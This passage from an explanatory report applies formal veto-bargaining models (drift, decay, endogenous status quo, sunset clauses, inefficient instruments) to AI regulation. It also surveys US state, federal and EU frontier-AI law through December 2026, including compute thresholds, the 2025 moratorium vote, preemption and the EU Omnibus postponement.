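Suppose a law imposes safety duties on the developer of any AI model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and nobody amends the law. Developers keep making training more efficient, so each level of capability takes less compute over time. If efficiency triples every year, a capability that needed 10^26 FLOP at enactment needs 10^26 / 3^*t* FLOP after *t* years. Developers also spend more compute on their largest models. In the table, we assume that the largest training run uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP at enactment and that this amount grows fivefold each year.

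| Years after enactment | Compute for the capability that first needed 10^26 | Largest training run | A run one tenth as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^24 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^27 | 6.3 × 10^26 |

After two years, a developer can reproduce the original capability with a ninth of the threshold compute, and so has no duties under the law. Over the same period, the largest training run grows from half the threshold to about twelve times the threshold. The law then also covers developers who use only a tenth as much compute as the leader, much as the 200-transaction rule came to cover small shops.

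These changes do not cancel out. The law increasingly covers too few models if legislators wanted to regulate every model with a certain dangerous capability, but it covers too many if they wanted to regulate only the few leading developers. Whether the threshold has become too high or too low therefore depends on its purpose, which can't be inferred from the number alone.

Both growth rates are close to estimates from 2024. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a gain of 2.8 times a year. Their range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, which implies that after two years the original capability would need between 3.6 × 10^24 and 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimate is based on how well models predict text, and the compute needed for a particular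 dangerous capability may fall at a different rate. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that the training compute of frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. Both estimates predate the models of 2025 and 2026, so the rates in the table are better read as assumptions than as forecasts. Even with a halving time of 14 months, the original capability would fall below the threshold within months if it had needed just over 10^26 FLOP at enactment.

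A regulator could change the law's coverage without an amendment if the statute left "training compute" vague. For example, it might count the compute a developer uses to generate artificial training data. That would be conversion, and it could offset some of the drift. A precise definition would prevent such changes, unless the statute also gave someone the power to update the threshold.

Drift does not always make an amendment easier to pass. In the earlier minimum-wage example, inflation eventually gave both parties a reason to raise the wage. But one veto player might want to lower the compute threshold to 10^25 so that it covers efficient but dangerous models, while another might want to raise it to 10^27 to spare smaller developers. Any change to the number would make one of them worse off, so the threshold would stay at 10^26. They might still agree to replace it with a test of what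 a model can do, if the test covered the dangerous models and exempted the rest.

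## Models of veto bargaining when conditions keep changing

When the effects of a fixed law change, veto players sometimes come to agree to amend it, as the two parties did over the eroded minimum wage, and sometimes stay deadlocked, as they might over a compute threshold. Several formal models help explain the difference, and a small invented example introduces them.

Suppose the veto players care about an outcome *y*, such as how much AI systems do without human oversight. It depends on the state of technology *s* and on the restriction *p* that the law imposes:

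*y* = *s* − *p*

Technology starts at 1 and advances by 1 each period. The law imposes no restriction at first, so *p* is 0 and the outcome is 1 in period 1, 2 in period 2, and so on. Three veto players have ideal outcomes of 2, 3 and 5, and all three must agree to any change in *p*. For now, they judge a proposal only by its effect on the current outcome.

### The most permissive player sets the date

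The player at 2 wants a restriction from period 3, and the player at 3 wants one from period 4. The player at 5 vetoes it in period 4, because it would move the outcome further from 5, and would also block one in period 5, when the outcome is exactly what that player wants. In period 6 the outcome exceeds all three ideals for the first time, and a restriction passes. Without the player at 5, the other two would have acted in period 4. Removing only the player at 3 would not change the date, because its ideal lies between those of the other two, which absorb it. Adding a player at 8 would delay the law until period 9.

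The terms of the law depend on who proposes it. If the player at 5 does, a restriction of 1 brings the outcome back to 5, and the players can keep it there by tightening the law by 1 each period. The player at 2 or 3 would propose a tighter restriction. The player at 5 likes an outcome of 4 as much as one of 6, so in period 6 the others could obtain 4. If they waited, they could obtain 3 in period 7 or 2 in period 8. Their bargaining position improves as the default gets worse, as in Romer and Rosenthal's model, but they have to accept worse outcomes while they wait.

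New laws often take effect some time after they pass. In each period of the table, the player at 5 proposes a restriction that would return the current outcome to 5 if it took effect immediately. The last column shows what happens if each restriction takes effect two periods later.

| Period | Outcome with no law | Outcome if laws apply at once | Outcome if laws apply after two periods |
|---|---|---|---|
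| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| 8 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| 9 | 9 | 5 | 7 |

With the delay, the outcome settles at 7, which is 2 above what even the most permissive player wants, because every restriction is two periods out of date when it starts. Players who allowed for the delay could vote in period 6 for a restriction of 3, which would bring the outcome down to 5 in period 8. If they looked further ahead, they could vote in period 4 for a restriction that starts in period 6, and the outcome would never exceed 5.

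Faster technological change makes the last player agree sooner but increases the overshoot. If *s* rose by 2 each period, the law would pass in period 4, and with the same delay the outcome would settle at 9.

The unanimity core in this example runs from 2 to 5. While the outcome is inside the core, each advance in technology makes at least one player better off and another worse off. Above 5, each advance makes all three worse off. Models give very different results depending on whether the outcome is inside the core or above it.

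### Drift that some players welcome

*Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World* (Callander and Krehbiel 2012) models drift inside the core. The legislature needs a supermajority to pass a law, so two pivotal members, L on the left and R on the right, must both agree to any change. In each of two periods, the outcome equals the policy plus the state of the world, which is zero in the first period and then shifts up or down by γ with equal probability. Everyone sees the shift before voting again. Each member's loss is the square of the distance between the outcome and her ideal, so she prefers a steady outcome to one that fluctuates around the same average.

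If a law can only set a single policy, drift does not end the deadlock. After a shift to the right, L wants to correct the policy, but R has gained from the shift and refuses. After a shift to the left, R wants the correction and L refuses. The statute stays the same in either case, and only the outcome changes. Callander and Krehbiel avoid the term "status quo" because it would mean different things at different stages of their model. They refer instead to inherited statutes and policies, and distinguish between gridlock in statutes, in policies, and in outcomes.

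The two members can nevertheless agree to let an agency choose the policy. In one of the paper's examples, L's ideal is 0, R's is 2, the existing law produces an outcome of 1.5, and γ is 0.5. An agency that prefers 1.45 would adjust the policy after the shift to keep the outcome at 1.45 in both periods. The table gives each member's expected total loss.

| Member | Keep the existing law | Delegate to an agency at 1.45 |
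|---|---|---|
| L | 4.75 | 4.21 |
| R | 0.75 | 0.61 |

Both members gain, including R, who would prefer an outcome above 1.5. Callander and Krehbiel show that the same holds for any agency whose ideal point *a* satisfies

*r* − √((*r* − *s*₀)² + γ²/2) ≤ *a* ≤ *l* + √((*s*₀ − *l*)² + γ²/2),

where *l* and *r* are the ideals of L and R and *s*₀ is the existing law. In the example, the range runs from 1.39 to 1.54. The term γ²/2 reflects how much the members value stability. If γ is zero, the range shrinks to the existing law and the members have no reason to delegate.

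Legislators could agree to make the same adjustments themselves, but whoever gained from the shift would break the agreement. Callander explains the problem in an interview, *Cheer Up, Americans! Gridlock and Bureaucrats Actually Improve Our Politics* (Andrews, 2015). Politicians who disagree over whether the top tax rate should be 33 or 39 percent may all want to smooth the effects of taxes as the economy rises and falls, but a Congress cannot bind later ones to do so. An agency can carry out the bargain because, once a law has delegated the choice, taking it back would require another supermajority, the same requirement that prevents legislators from adjusting policy themselves.

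The model also allows laws that limit what the agency may do. The member who writes the law usually adds limits that pull the outcome towards her own ideal, even when the others would have accepted an unconstrained agency. These limits stop the agency from fully offsetting the drift, so she gets a larger share of a smaller total gain.

The assumption that drift is equally likely to go either way is doubtful for AI, because the capability of the leading models has mostly risen. If everyone in the example knew that the outcome would rise by 0.5, the same calculation would give a range of 1.65 to 1.77. L would have to accept an immediate move away from its ideal to prevent a larger one later. Delegation would still be possible, but on terms closer to what the member favoured by drift wants.

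### Decay that hurts everyone

The United States Congress has passed more than 20,000 statutes since 1789 and still passes several hundred in each two-year term. In *Dynamic Policymaking with Decay*, Callander and Martin (2016) ask why Congress has not run out of laws to change, if every law inside the core is safe from amendment. Part of their answer is that laws decay, meaning that they come to work less well for everyone. This differs from the erosion of the minimum wage, which benefits employers. When cars spread through American cities in the early twentieth century, for example, thousands of children died in traffic. All sides agreed that the old traffic rules had to change, but this did not settle what should replace them, and the new rules favoured drivers over pedestrians.

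In the model, a proposer makes offers that a voter accepts or rejects. A law has a political position *x*, over which they disagree, and a quality, which both want to be as high as possible. Quality falls at a constant rate λ, and any new law restores it completely. The voter's ideal position is 0, the proposer's is a positive number π, and the law starts at 0. If quality did not fall, the voter would reject every change.

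With decay, the voter loses λ*t* if she keeps the old law for a time *t*. Moving to position *x* costs her α*x*², where α measures how much she cares about position. She therefore accepts a new law as long as α*x*² is no greater than λ*t*, and the proposer can move the law to

*x*(*t*) = √(λ*t*/α)

until it reaches π. If λ and α are both 1 and π is 3, the law reaches 1 after one period, 2 after four and 3 after nine. When the players can legislate at any moment, they remove decay as soon as it appears, so nobody ever experiences it. An outside observer would see the voter repeatedly giving ground for no apparent reason, although she does so because each refusal would leave her with a worse law.

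Even a voter who looks ahead cannot stop the law from ending up at π. She could threaten to reject every offer, but the old law would eventually become so bad that she would accept even the proposer's ideal. The proposer knows this and can always find an offer that she prefers to waiting. If both players are risk-averse, they would do better with a fixed compromise than with this gradual movement, but the proposer cannot credibly promise to stop there. The law reaches π partly because the same proposer controls the agenda throughout. Callander and Martin acknowledge that elections would change who makes the offers and so keep the law moving.

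Laws change almost too easily in this model, so Callander and Martin add obstacles. If making a proposal takes effort, the proposer lets some decay build up first. If the voter learns about decay before the proposer does, the proposer has to guess how much the voter will concede and sometimes asks for too much. The voter is more likely to refuse when little decay has occurred, so slow problems can accumulate while sudden ones get a quick response. A gradual loss of human oversight over AI might bring a slower legal response than one conspicuous accident, even if it did as much harm. This prediction depends on the voter learning about decay first, because offers always pass when the proposer does.

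In the three-player example, outcomes above 5 resemble decay because every further advance hurts all three players. Between 3 and 5, the player at 5 gains from each advance, and the model gives no reason to expect a new law.

### Why players with similar interests disagree

The models so far show when players agree that an old law has become worse, but players also have to consider whether they will be able to change a new law later. A new law normally becomes the default in later bargaining, which is called an endogenous status quo. Dziuda and Loeper (2010), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, show that this can lead players to reject changes that would benefit all of them now. For instance, fiscal conservatives may oppose extra spending during a recession, even if they think it is necessary, because they expect others to block cuts once the economy recovers.

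An invented case shows how this could work for AI. Players A and B have a loose rule in force, and both would gain from a strict one in the current period, B by 0.5. There is one more period after this one, and three situations are equally likely in it:

- AI proves dangerous, and both players want the strict rule.
- AI proves harmless, and both want the loose rule.
- The evidence is mixed, so A prefers the strict rule by 3 and B prefers the loose rule by 3.

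The inherited rule matters only if the evidence is mixed, because otherwise the players agree on what to do. If the evidence is mixed, the rule already in force stays. Accepting the strict rule now gives B a one-third chance of losing 3 in the next period. That lowers B's expected payoff by 1, which is more than the 0.5 B gains today. B therefore vetoes the rule, even though both players favor it for the current period and have a two-thirds chance of agreeing in the next one.

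Dziuda and Loeper's general model has two players and two policies, and each player's preference between the policies changes randomly from period to period. A player votes for a policy only if she currently prefers it by more than some threshold. The default matters only when the players disagree, so her threshold depends on what she expects to want in those cases. Dziuda and Loeper call the resulting bias partisanship, because it comes from her differences with the other player and may not match what she wants on average.

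Partisanship can reinforce itself. B's veto adds a disagreement that the players' current interests alone would not produce. If B expects more such disagreements, B has a stronger reason to protect the default in earlier periods, because the default will matter more. When the players favour opposite defaults, the bias grows with the number of periods left and with their patience. In one numerical example, the two players' preferences agree with probability 0.64 in each period, yet the policy never changes if they are patient enough. Such gridlock can occur between players with arbitrarily similar preferences, according to the published version of the paper (Dziuda and Loeper, 2016).

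A higher supermajority requirement makes this problem worse because it gives vetoes to members whose preferences are further apart, and they become more partisan when they expect more disagreement. Under simple majority rule, the median member decides every vote and has no reason to be partisan. In one of Dziuda and Loeper's examples, each player would rather let the other decide alone than keep their own veto, because a policy that responds to the other's wishes is better for each than one that never responds.

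Players are also less partisan when they expect current conditions to last, because they are less likely to want the old policy back soon. A veto player who thinks the dangers of AI will persist therefore has less to fear from a permanent law than one who thinks they may turn out to be exaggerated.

### The case for sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. In the example, B would accept a strict rule that reverted to the loose one after a period, since B would gain 0.5 now and could still insist on the loose rule later. Legislators usually defend such clauses as a way to review how a law works or to limit an emergency measure. Dziuda and Loeper argue that a sunset clause lets players respond to current conditions because today's choice doesn't become tomorrow's default.

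Under fairly mild conditions, a suitable fixed default provably makes the two players better off in total than an endogenous status quo. The proof concerns the better of the two possible defaults, so it does not support a clause that reverts to the worse one. There are exceptions, because under an endogenous status quo a partisan player sometimes votes for a policy she mildly dislikes in order to secure it as the default. This can raise total welfare if the other player strongly wants that policy.

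Players may refuse a sunset clause even if it would help them both on average. If B gained 1.5 from the strict rule today, B would accept it as a permanent law. A would then veto the clause, because a permanent law would give A the advantage if the evidence turned out mixed. A sunset clause is most useful for winning over a reluctant player, and the other players have little reason to offer one to a player who would agree without it.

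### Why legislators choose worse instruments

Legislators' fear that a law will be permanent can also affect what kind of law they pass. In *Gridlock and Inefficient Policy Instruments*, Austen-Smith, Dziuda and colleagues (2018) ask why governments often regulate pollution with quotas and technology standards, even though economists of different political views tend to recommend taxes as cheaper. In their model, legislators may prefer a law that is easier to repeal, even if it is worse for everyone.

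The table gives invented payoffs that satisfy the conditions of their two-period example. L favours intervention more than R does, and both must agree to any change. Each gets a payoff of 0 if there is no law. The country is in crisis in the first period, and crisis and calm are equally likely in the second.

| Situation | Player | Efficient law | Inefficient law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | L | +9 | +7 |
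| Crisis | R | +2 | +1.8 |
| Calm | L | +1 | −1 |
| Calm | R | −6 | −6.2 |

Both players prefer the efficient law to the inefficient one in every situation. But if they adopt the efficient law now and calm follows, L will still like it and veto its repeal. R would gain 2 today but lose an expected 3 next period, so R rejects the efficient law.

The inefficient law is different because L also wants to remove it in calm times. If R proposes during a calm period, the players repeal it. If L proposes, they replace it with the efficient law, which R dislikes slightly less. With each player equally likely to propose, R's expected loss next period is a quarter of 6, or 1.5, which is less than the 1.8 that R gains today. R therefore accepts the inefficient law, and L accepts it too, because the alternative is no law during the crisis. Both players are better off than if the inefficient law had not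 been an option.

This bargain is possible because the law's inefficiency hurts L, who would otherwise defend the law. If it hurt only R, the law would be no easier to repeal. Austen-Smith and colleagues expect inefficient laws mainly when the players are moderately far apart. Players who are close together can rely on each other to repeal an efficient law, while players who are very far apart would fail to repeal either kind. The researchers also expect inefficient laws when conditions are volatile, since a bad law is worse for players who expect to keep it for a long time.

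They suggest that some Republicans may have blocked a carbon tax under President Obama because they expected him to regulate power plants anyway and thought the regulations would be easier to undo. The next administration did try to repeal them. The case fits the model only loosely, because the Obama administration introduced the regulations itself, while the model requires both players to consent. If the reasoning applies to AI, some legislators who accept a cumbersome law may understand the alternatives but think the law's supporters are unlikely to defend it for long.

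### When change makes agreement easier or harder

Callander and Martin conclude that a changing world breaks gridlock, while Dziuda and Loeper conclude that it can cause gridlock. The difference comes mainly from what the players expect to want later. In Callander and Martin's model, decay makes the old law worse for everyone, and nobody will want it back. In Dziuda and Loeper's model, conditions can reverse, so a player who agrees to a new policy may soon want the old one and be unable to get it.

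Both forces can be present at once. In period 6 of the three-player example, the outcome is 6, and the player at 5, who makes the proposals, would like a restriction of 1. Suppose technology is equally likely to keep advancing next period or to fall back permanently to 4, perhaps because an important method proves unreliable. If it falls back after the restriction has passed, the outcome will be 3 instead of 4. The other two players will veto repeal, and the player at 5 will lose 1 in every later period. By waiting, that player loses only 1, in period 6, because the players can still pass a restriction in period 7 if technology advances. The player at 5 therefore does better to wait if more than two periods remain, even though all three players would prefer a lower outcome now.

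A sunset clause that ended the restriction after one period would remove this reason to wait. So would a law that required an agency to keep the outcome from rising above 5, since the agency would lift the restriction if technology fell back. With a sunset clause, the players have to agree again each period, and whoever controls the agenda gains power as the outcome without a law gets worse. Delegating to an agency avoids these repeated negotiations, but the players have to trust it to follow its instructions and to notice when conditions change.

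The models differ on whether an agenda setter benefits from a capable agency. In Callander and Krehbiel's model, the member who writes the law gains when an agency offsets drift, although she may limit its discretion. Callander and Martin point out that an agency that repaired decay would deprive the agenda setter of bargaining power, so she may prefer rules that stop it from adapting. They suggest this may partly explain the complicated procedures of American agencies. An agenda setter who expects a future AI crisis to help pass her preferred law would have the same reason to keep a regulator weak.

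All four papers are theoretical and use examples to show that their mechanisms are plausible. They are more useful for identifying which facts matter in a deadlock over AI than for predicting how long it will last. Those facts are whether further scaling already hurts every veto player, whether any of them expects to want a restriction lifted later, and who would control the agenda then.

### If harm is irreversible

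In these models, the players can recover from earlier mistakes. A new law restores quality completely in Callander and Martin's model, and in the other three, payoffs in each period depend only on the policy and conditions at the time. The models therefore don't cover irreversible harm, and its consequences have to be inferred from the three-player example.

Suppose the outcome can stop rising but never fall, because nobody can recall an AI system once enough people have copied it. If the players agree in period 6 and the law applies at once, the outcome stays at 6. With a two-period delay, it stays at 7. The players at 2 and 3 can no longer use agenda control to obtain an outcome of 4, because no law can lower the outcome. The most permissive player's ideal point now affects the permanent outcome as well as when the law passes.

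A player at 5 who foresaw this would agree earlier. With a two-period delay, a law that takes effect in period 6 has to pass in period 4, when the outcome is still below that player's ideal. The player would have to act on a forecast before experiencing any harm, and a player who doubted the forecast would have no reason to agree yet.

Players may also share a forecast and still disagree about what to do. Suppose all three believe that moving from 4 to 5 has a 10 percent chance of causing permanent damage, which each of them counts as a loss of 30. The expected loss is 3. Under a restriction that holds the outcome at 4 instead of 5, the player at 5 would lose one unit per period. If that player considers the next five periods, the total loss is 5, which exceeds the expected loss from damage, so the player vetoes the restriction. For the player at 3, the restriction would avoid the expected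 damage and also keep the outcome closer to that player's ideal.

If the damage then occurs, all three may wish they had acted, but agreeing then can only prevent further damage. Waiting keeps options open for a player who fears a law that others will not let her repeal, but when harm is irreversible, waiting can also remove options. Sunset clauses and delegation could make an early restriction more acceptable, but the players would have to adopt them before the damage occurred, and the most permissive player would still have to consent.

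## The law on frontier AI as the status quo

The most direct way to apply Tsebelis's theory to AI is to treat the legal baseline as the status quo. Veto players vote on legal acts, such as bills, amendments and repeals, and can block only acts that someone has proposed. Blocking an act therefore preserves the law as it would have been without that act, including any changes that earlier laws have already scheduled.

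The premise that veto players vote on legal acts comes from veto player theory. A company can decide to train a larger model without any senator's agreement, so no senator is a veto player over that decision. The premise leaves out some government action, because presidents and agencies can also act without a legislative vote. The president is the only veto player over anything he can do by executive order.

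People without a vote can also help to stop a bill. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes HB 286, a bill by the Utah Republican legislator Doug Fiefia that proposed that developers of the largest models publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Senate, leaving Utah law unchanged. In Tsebelis's terms, the Utah Senate blocked the bill, and the White House may have influenced what the Senate wanted.

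Whether deadlock benefits AI companies depends on the current law and on which bills would otherwise pass. Suppose the law stands at 1 on the earlier scale, which runs from 0 (no binding limits on AI) to 10 (a halt to its development). A chamber that blocks a move to 3 spares developers new duties, while a chamber that blocks a move to 0 keeps their existing duties in place.

### What binds frontier developers in December 2026

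No US federal statute imposes safety duties specifically on developers of frontier models. Congress has never formally authorised the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Under an executive order of June 2026, the government asks for early access to AI models so that it can oversee them. Export controls on advanced chips restrict scaling, but mainly in China. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres, as Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

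The most specific duties come from three American states and the European Union.

| Law | Timing | Main duties for the largest developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar duties, with incident reports within 72 hours |
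| Illinois, SB 315 | Audits start in 2028 | Audits, among other safety duties |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the models against theft |

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and reserves its main duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies decide what goes into their safety frameworks, but they must comply with the frameworks they publish. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Each year, a state department must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, and the legislature decides whether to act on the advice.

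The EU rules go further. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and the Commission can change that threshold without a new law, provided that neither the Parliament nor the Council objects. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act, sets out the Commission's exclusive powers to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and request access to source code. It can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. (The United Kingdom has no statute on frontier AI, and China governs AI services largely through administrative rules.)

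Two of the American dates are still in the future, and only a new law or a court ruling could stop those duties from starting.

### Whether this is little regulation

In both the United States and the EU, a company can train and release a frontier model without a regulator's prior approval, and no law caps training compute. By that measure, frontier AI is far less regulated than medicines or airliners, which need a regulator's approval before they can be sold. The American penalties are also small. Under SB 53, a developer with annual revenue of 500 million dollars can be fined at most 0.2 percent of that revenue per violation. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or 600 million euros for a company with a turnover of 20 billion.

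The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). But state AI laws also cover matters such as deepfakes, workplace surveillance and algorithmic discrimination, and many of them put no duty on a company training a model. Some do apply to developers, such as a Texas law that prohibits developing AI that encourages people to kill themselves or commit crimes, according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026).

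General law also imposes duties on AI developers that a list of AI statutes would omit. A developer whose model injures someone may have to pay damages for negligence or for a defective product, and consumer protection law forbids deceptive claims about what a model can do. These duties can become stricter without a vote. Negligence law, for example, requires reasonable care, and what is reasonable depends partly on the precautions available. If most developers adopt a safety test, a court may hold the others to it. Courts have decided few such cases about frontier models, so nobody knows how demanding these duties will be.

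Liability deters least when the harm is largest, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. If a company worth $500 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $50 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $5 billion. Someone who worries mainly about catastrophes can call the legal baseline light even after counting liability, while a small company that has to follow different rules in many states may find it burdensome.

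In veto player theory, the amount of regulation matters less than where the law stands relative to what the veto players want. Even a light law can face a proposal to loosen it, and in 2025 the United States Senate had to decide on such a proposal.

### The moratorium vote of July 2025

In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a large tax and spending bill. The bill went through reconciliation, so its opponents could not filibuster it. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington, Senate rules keep provisions that are mainly about non-budgetary policy out of reconciliation bills. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition for additional federal broadband money. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, accepted the change.

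The moratorium needed a majority in each chamber and the president's agreement. Republicans controlled both chambers only narrowly. The Senate eventually passed the whole bill by 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie, so any one of the 50 senators who supported it could have blocked it by demanding changes that the others refused.

Axios (2025) reported that several Republicans disliked the moratorium because their states already had AI rules they valued and because it put broadband grants at risk. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors also opposed it. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, agreed with Cruz to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some laws, but then abandoned the deal. She told MeriTalk that Congress could not stop states from protecting their citizens until it passed federal rules on children's online safety and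 privacy. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to adopt her amendment removing the moratorium.

The opposition was smaller than that margin suggests. Cruz himself voted to strike the provision he had championed, so some of the 99 probably supported the moratorium but expected it to lose. The moratorium was already in the Senate's text, and a tied vote on the amendment would have left it there. Its opponents therefore needed a majority to remove it, although preventing agreement on the bill as a whole would also have kept the existing law.

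The failure to agree on a moratorium favoured state legislatures and attorneys general, and people who wanted stricter rules than Congress was likely to pass. It hurt companies that wanted one national rule. Matt Schruers, who leads CCIA, has argued that inconsistent state requirements are especially costly for smaller businesses, as Keith reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

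The default in this episode was mostly powers to make rules, since none of the three state frontier laws existed yet. California enacted SB 53 less than three months later, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The moratorium might not have prevented either. The House version would have banned state regulation outright, but the Senate version only made it cost states money, and the two sides disagreed about how much. Insurance Journal (2025) described the money at stake as a new $500 million fund. Maria Cantwell, the Senate Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, said the wording put $42 billion of broadband funding at risk, according to the committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. A rich state might have given up the smaller sum to keep its AI laws.

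Because the states kept their powers, the legal baseline continued to change while Congress remained divided. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) quotes Andy Jung, a lawyer at the technology policy group TechFreedom, who said in May 2026 that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets" to override state law. Each new state law creates people who would lose from a federal ban on such laws. Blocking a moratorium in 2025 therefore led to more regulation in 2026, which suggests that deadlock does not always suit AI companies.

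### Preemption since the vote

Federal preemption means that federal law displaces state law. As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a statute that preempts state AI laws. A second attempt, through the defence bill for fiscal year 2026, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

The executive branch then acted on its own. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists its main steps. In December 2025 the president signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal rules could override a law like Colorado's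 AI Act where the two conflict.

Neither step repeals a state law. Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can do so. Neil Chilson, a former commission official who welcomed the White House's legislative plans, also says the authority to preempt state laws ultimately rests with Congress. If they are right, state laws remain in force while Congress is deadlocked, unless courts find that they conflict with existing federal law.

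States can still change their own laws under pressure. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both sued over Colorado's AI Act. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement that EPIC said removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have contributed, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. Colorado's legislature and governor had to agree to the change, and Congress had no part in it.

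The leading proposal in Congress changed as its sponsors looked for support. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models. They split the draft into 11 bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One of them, the FRONTIER Act, would make frontier developers publish plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review. In return, it would bar states from adding obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting.

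After Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead, which would let stricter state laws stand. Suppose California's law stood at 2 on the earlier scale and Utah's at 0. A federal standard of 1 that replaced both would loosen the law in California and tighten it in Utah. A floor of 1 would also tighten Utah's law but would leave California's at 2. The floor would therefore not give companies looser rules in California or identical rules everywhere. According to Lau and colleagues, Obernolte had not agreed to the new version by 1 December.

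The other veto players remain despite the new majorities. Democrats will hold 56 of 100 Senate seats, so they need at least four Republicans to end a filibuster. If the president vetoes the bill, they need 67 votes in the Senate and about 290 in the House, where they have at least 259 members. The White House asked in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which a floor that preserves the strictest state laws would not provide. If these actors can't agree, the state laws remain and the RAISE Act starts on schedule. Deadlock would again help supporters of state regulation, although they would not get federal duties in states that have no frontier law.

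### The European postponement of 2026

In the EU, the default was that duties already written into law would take effect on set dates unless the legislators acted. The AI Act classifies certain uses of AI as high-risk, including in hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement. Duties for providers of these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in products such as medical devices.

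In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these duties as part of a package described in White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The proposal needed a majority in the European Parliament and a qualified majority in the Council, which means at least 55 percent of the member states, representing at least 65 percent of the population. Four governments that together represented more than 35 percent of the population could have blocked it, and so could a majority in the Parliament. Either group could have brought the duties into force on time by refusing to agree.

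The Parliament and the ministers both approved the postponement in June 2026, according to the trade association Leaseurope (2026). The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties would have applied. The legislators brought it into force on the third day after publication "as a matter of urgency", whereas new laws often take weeks. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, a delay of 16 months, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

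Failure of the talks would have benefited the people whom the duties protect, such as job applicants and borrowers, and perhaps companies that had already paid to comply. The providers of high-risk systems needed the agreement. In this case, more veto players or wider disagreement among them would have meant more regulation.

The preamble to the Omnibus suggests why some supporters of the AI Act might have accepted a delay. The technical standards that providers need in order to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise the providers. According to the preamble, starting on time would have raised costs without justification. A player who wants strict rules may still prefer a delay to duties that companies don't know how to meet, much as Romer and Rosenthal's voters would pay more to replace a bridge in poor condition. From December 2026, the Omnibus also bans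 AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The bans may have made the package more attractive to some members of the Parliament. If so, they were part of a trade across issues, which Tsebelis's model leaves out. The official text doesn't present them that way.

Some effects of the postponement will outlast the new dates. Under the amended Act, the duties apply to a high-risk system already on the market only if its provider significantly changes the design after the duties take effect. Once a provider has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling units of the same unchanged type. A hiring system that goes on sale in November 2027 can therefore remain exempt for years, whereas under the original timetable its provider would have had to comply from the first sale. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August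 2030 even if their design is unchanged. Blocking the Omnibus would have left fewer systems exempt.

The episode concerns AI law in general more than frontier AI. The Omnibus did not postpone the duties the table lists for general-purpose models, and it gave the EU's AI Office detailed powers to investigate and fine companies over the AI systems the office supervises. The National Law Review (2026) therefore warned companies not to treat the Omnibus as a broad pause in AI regulation.

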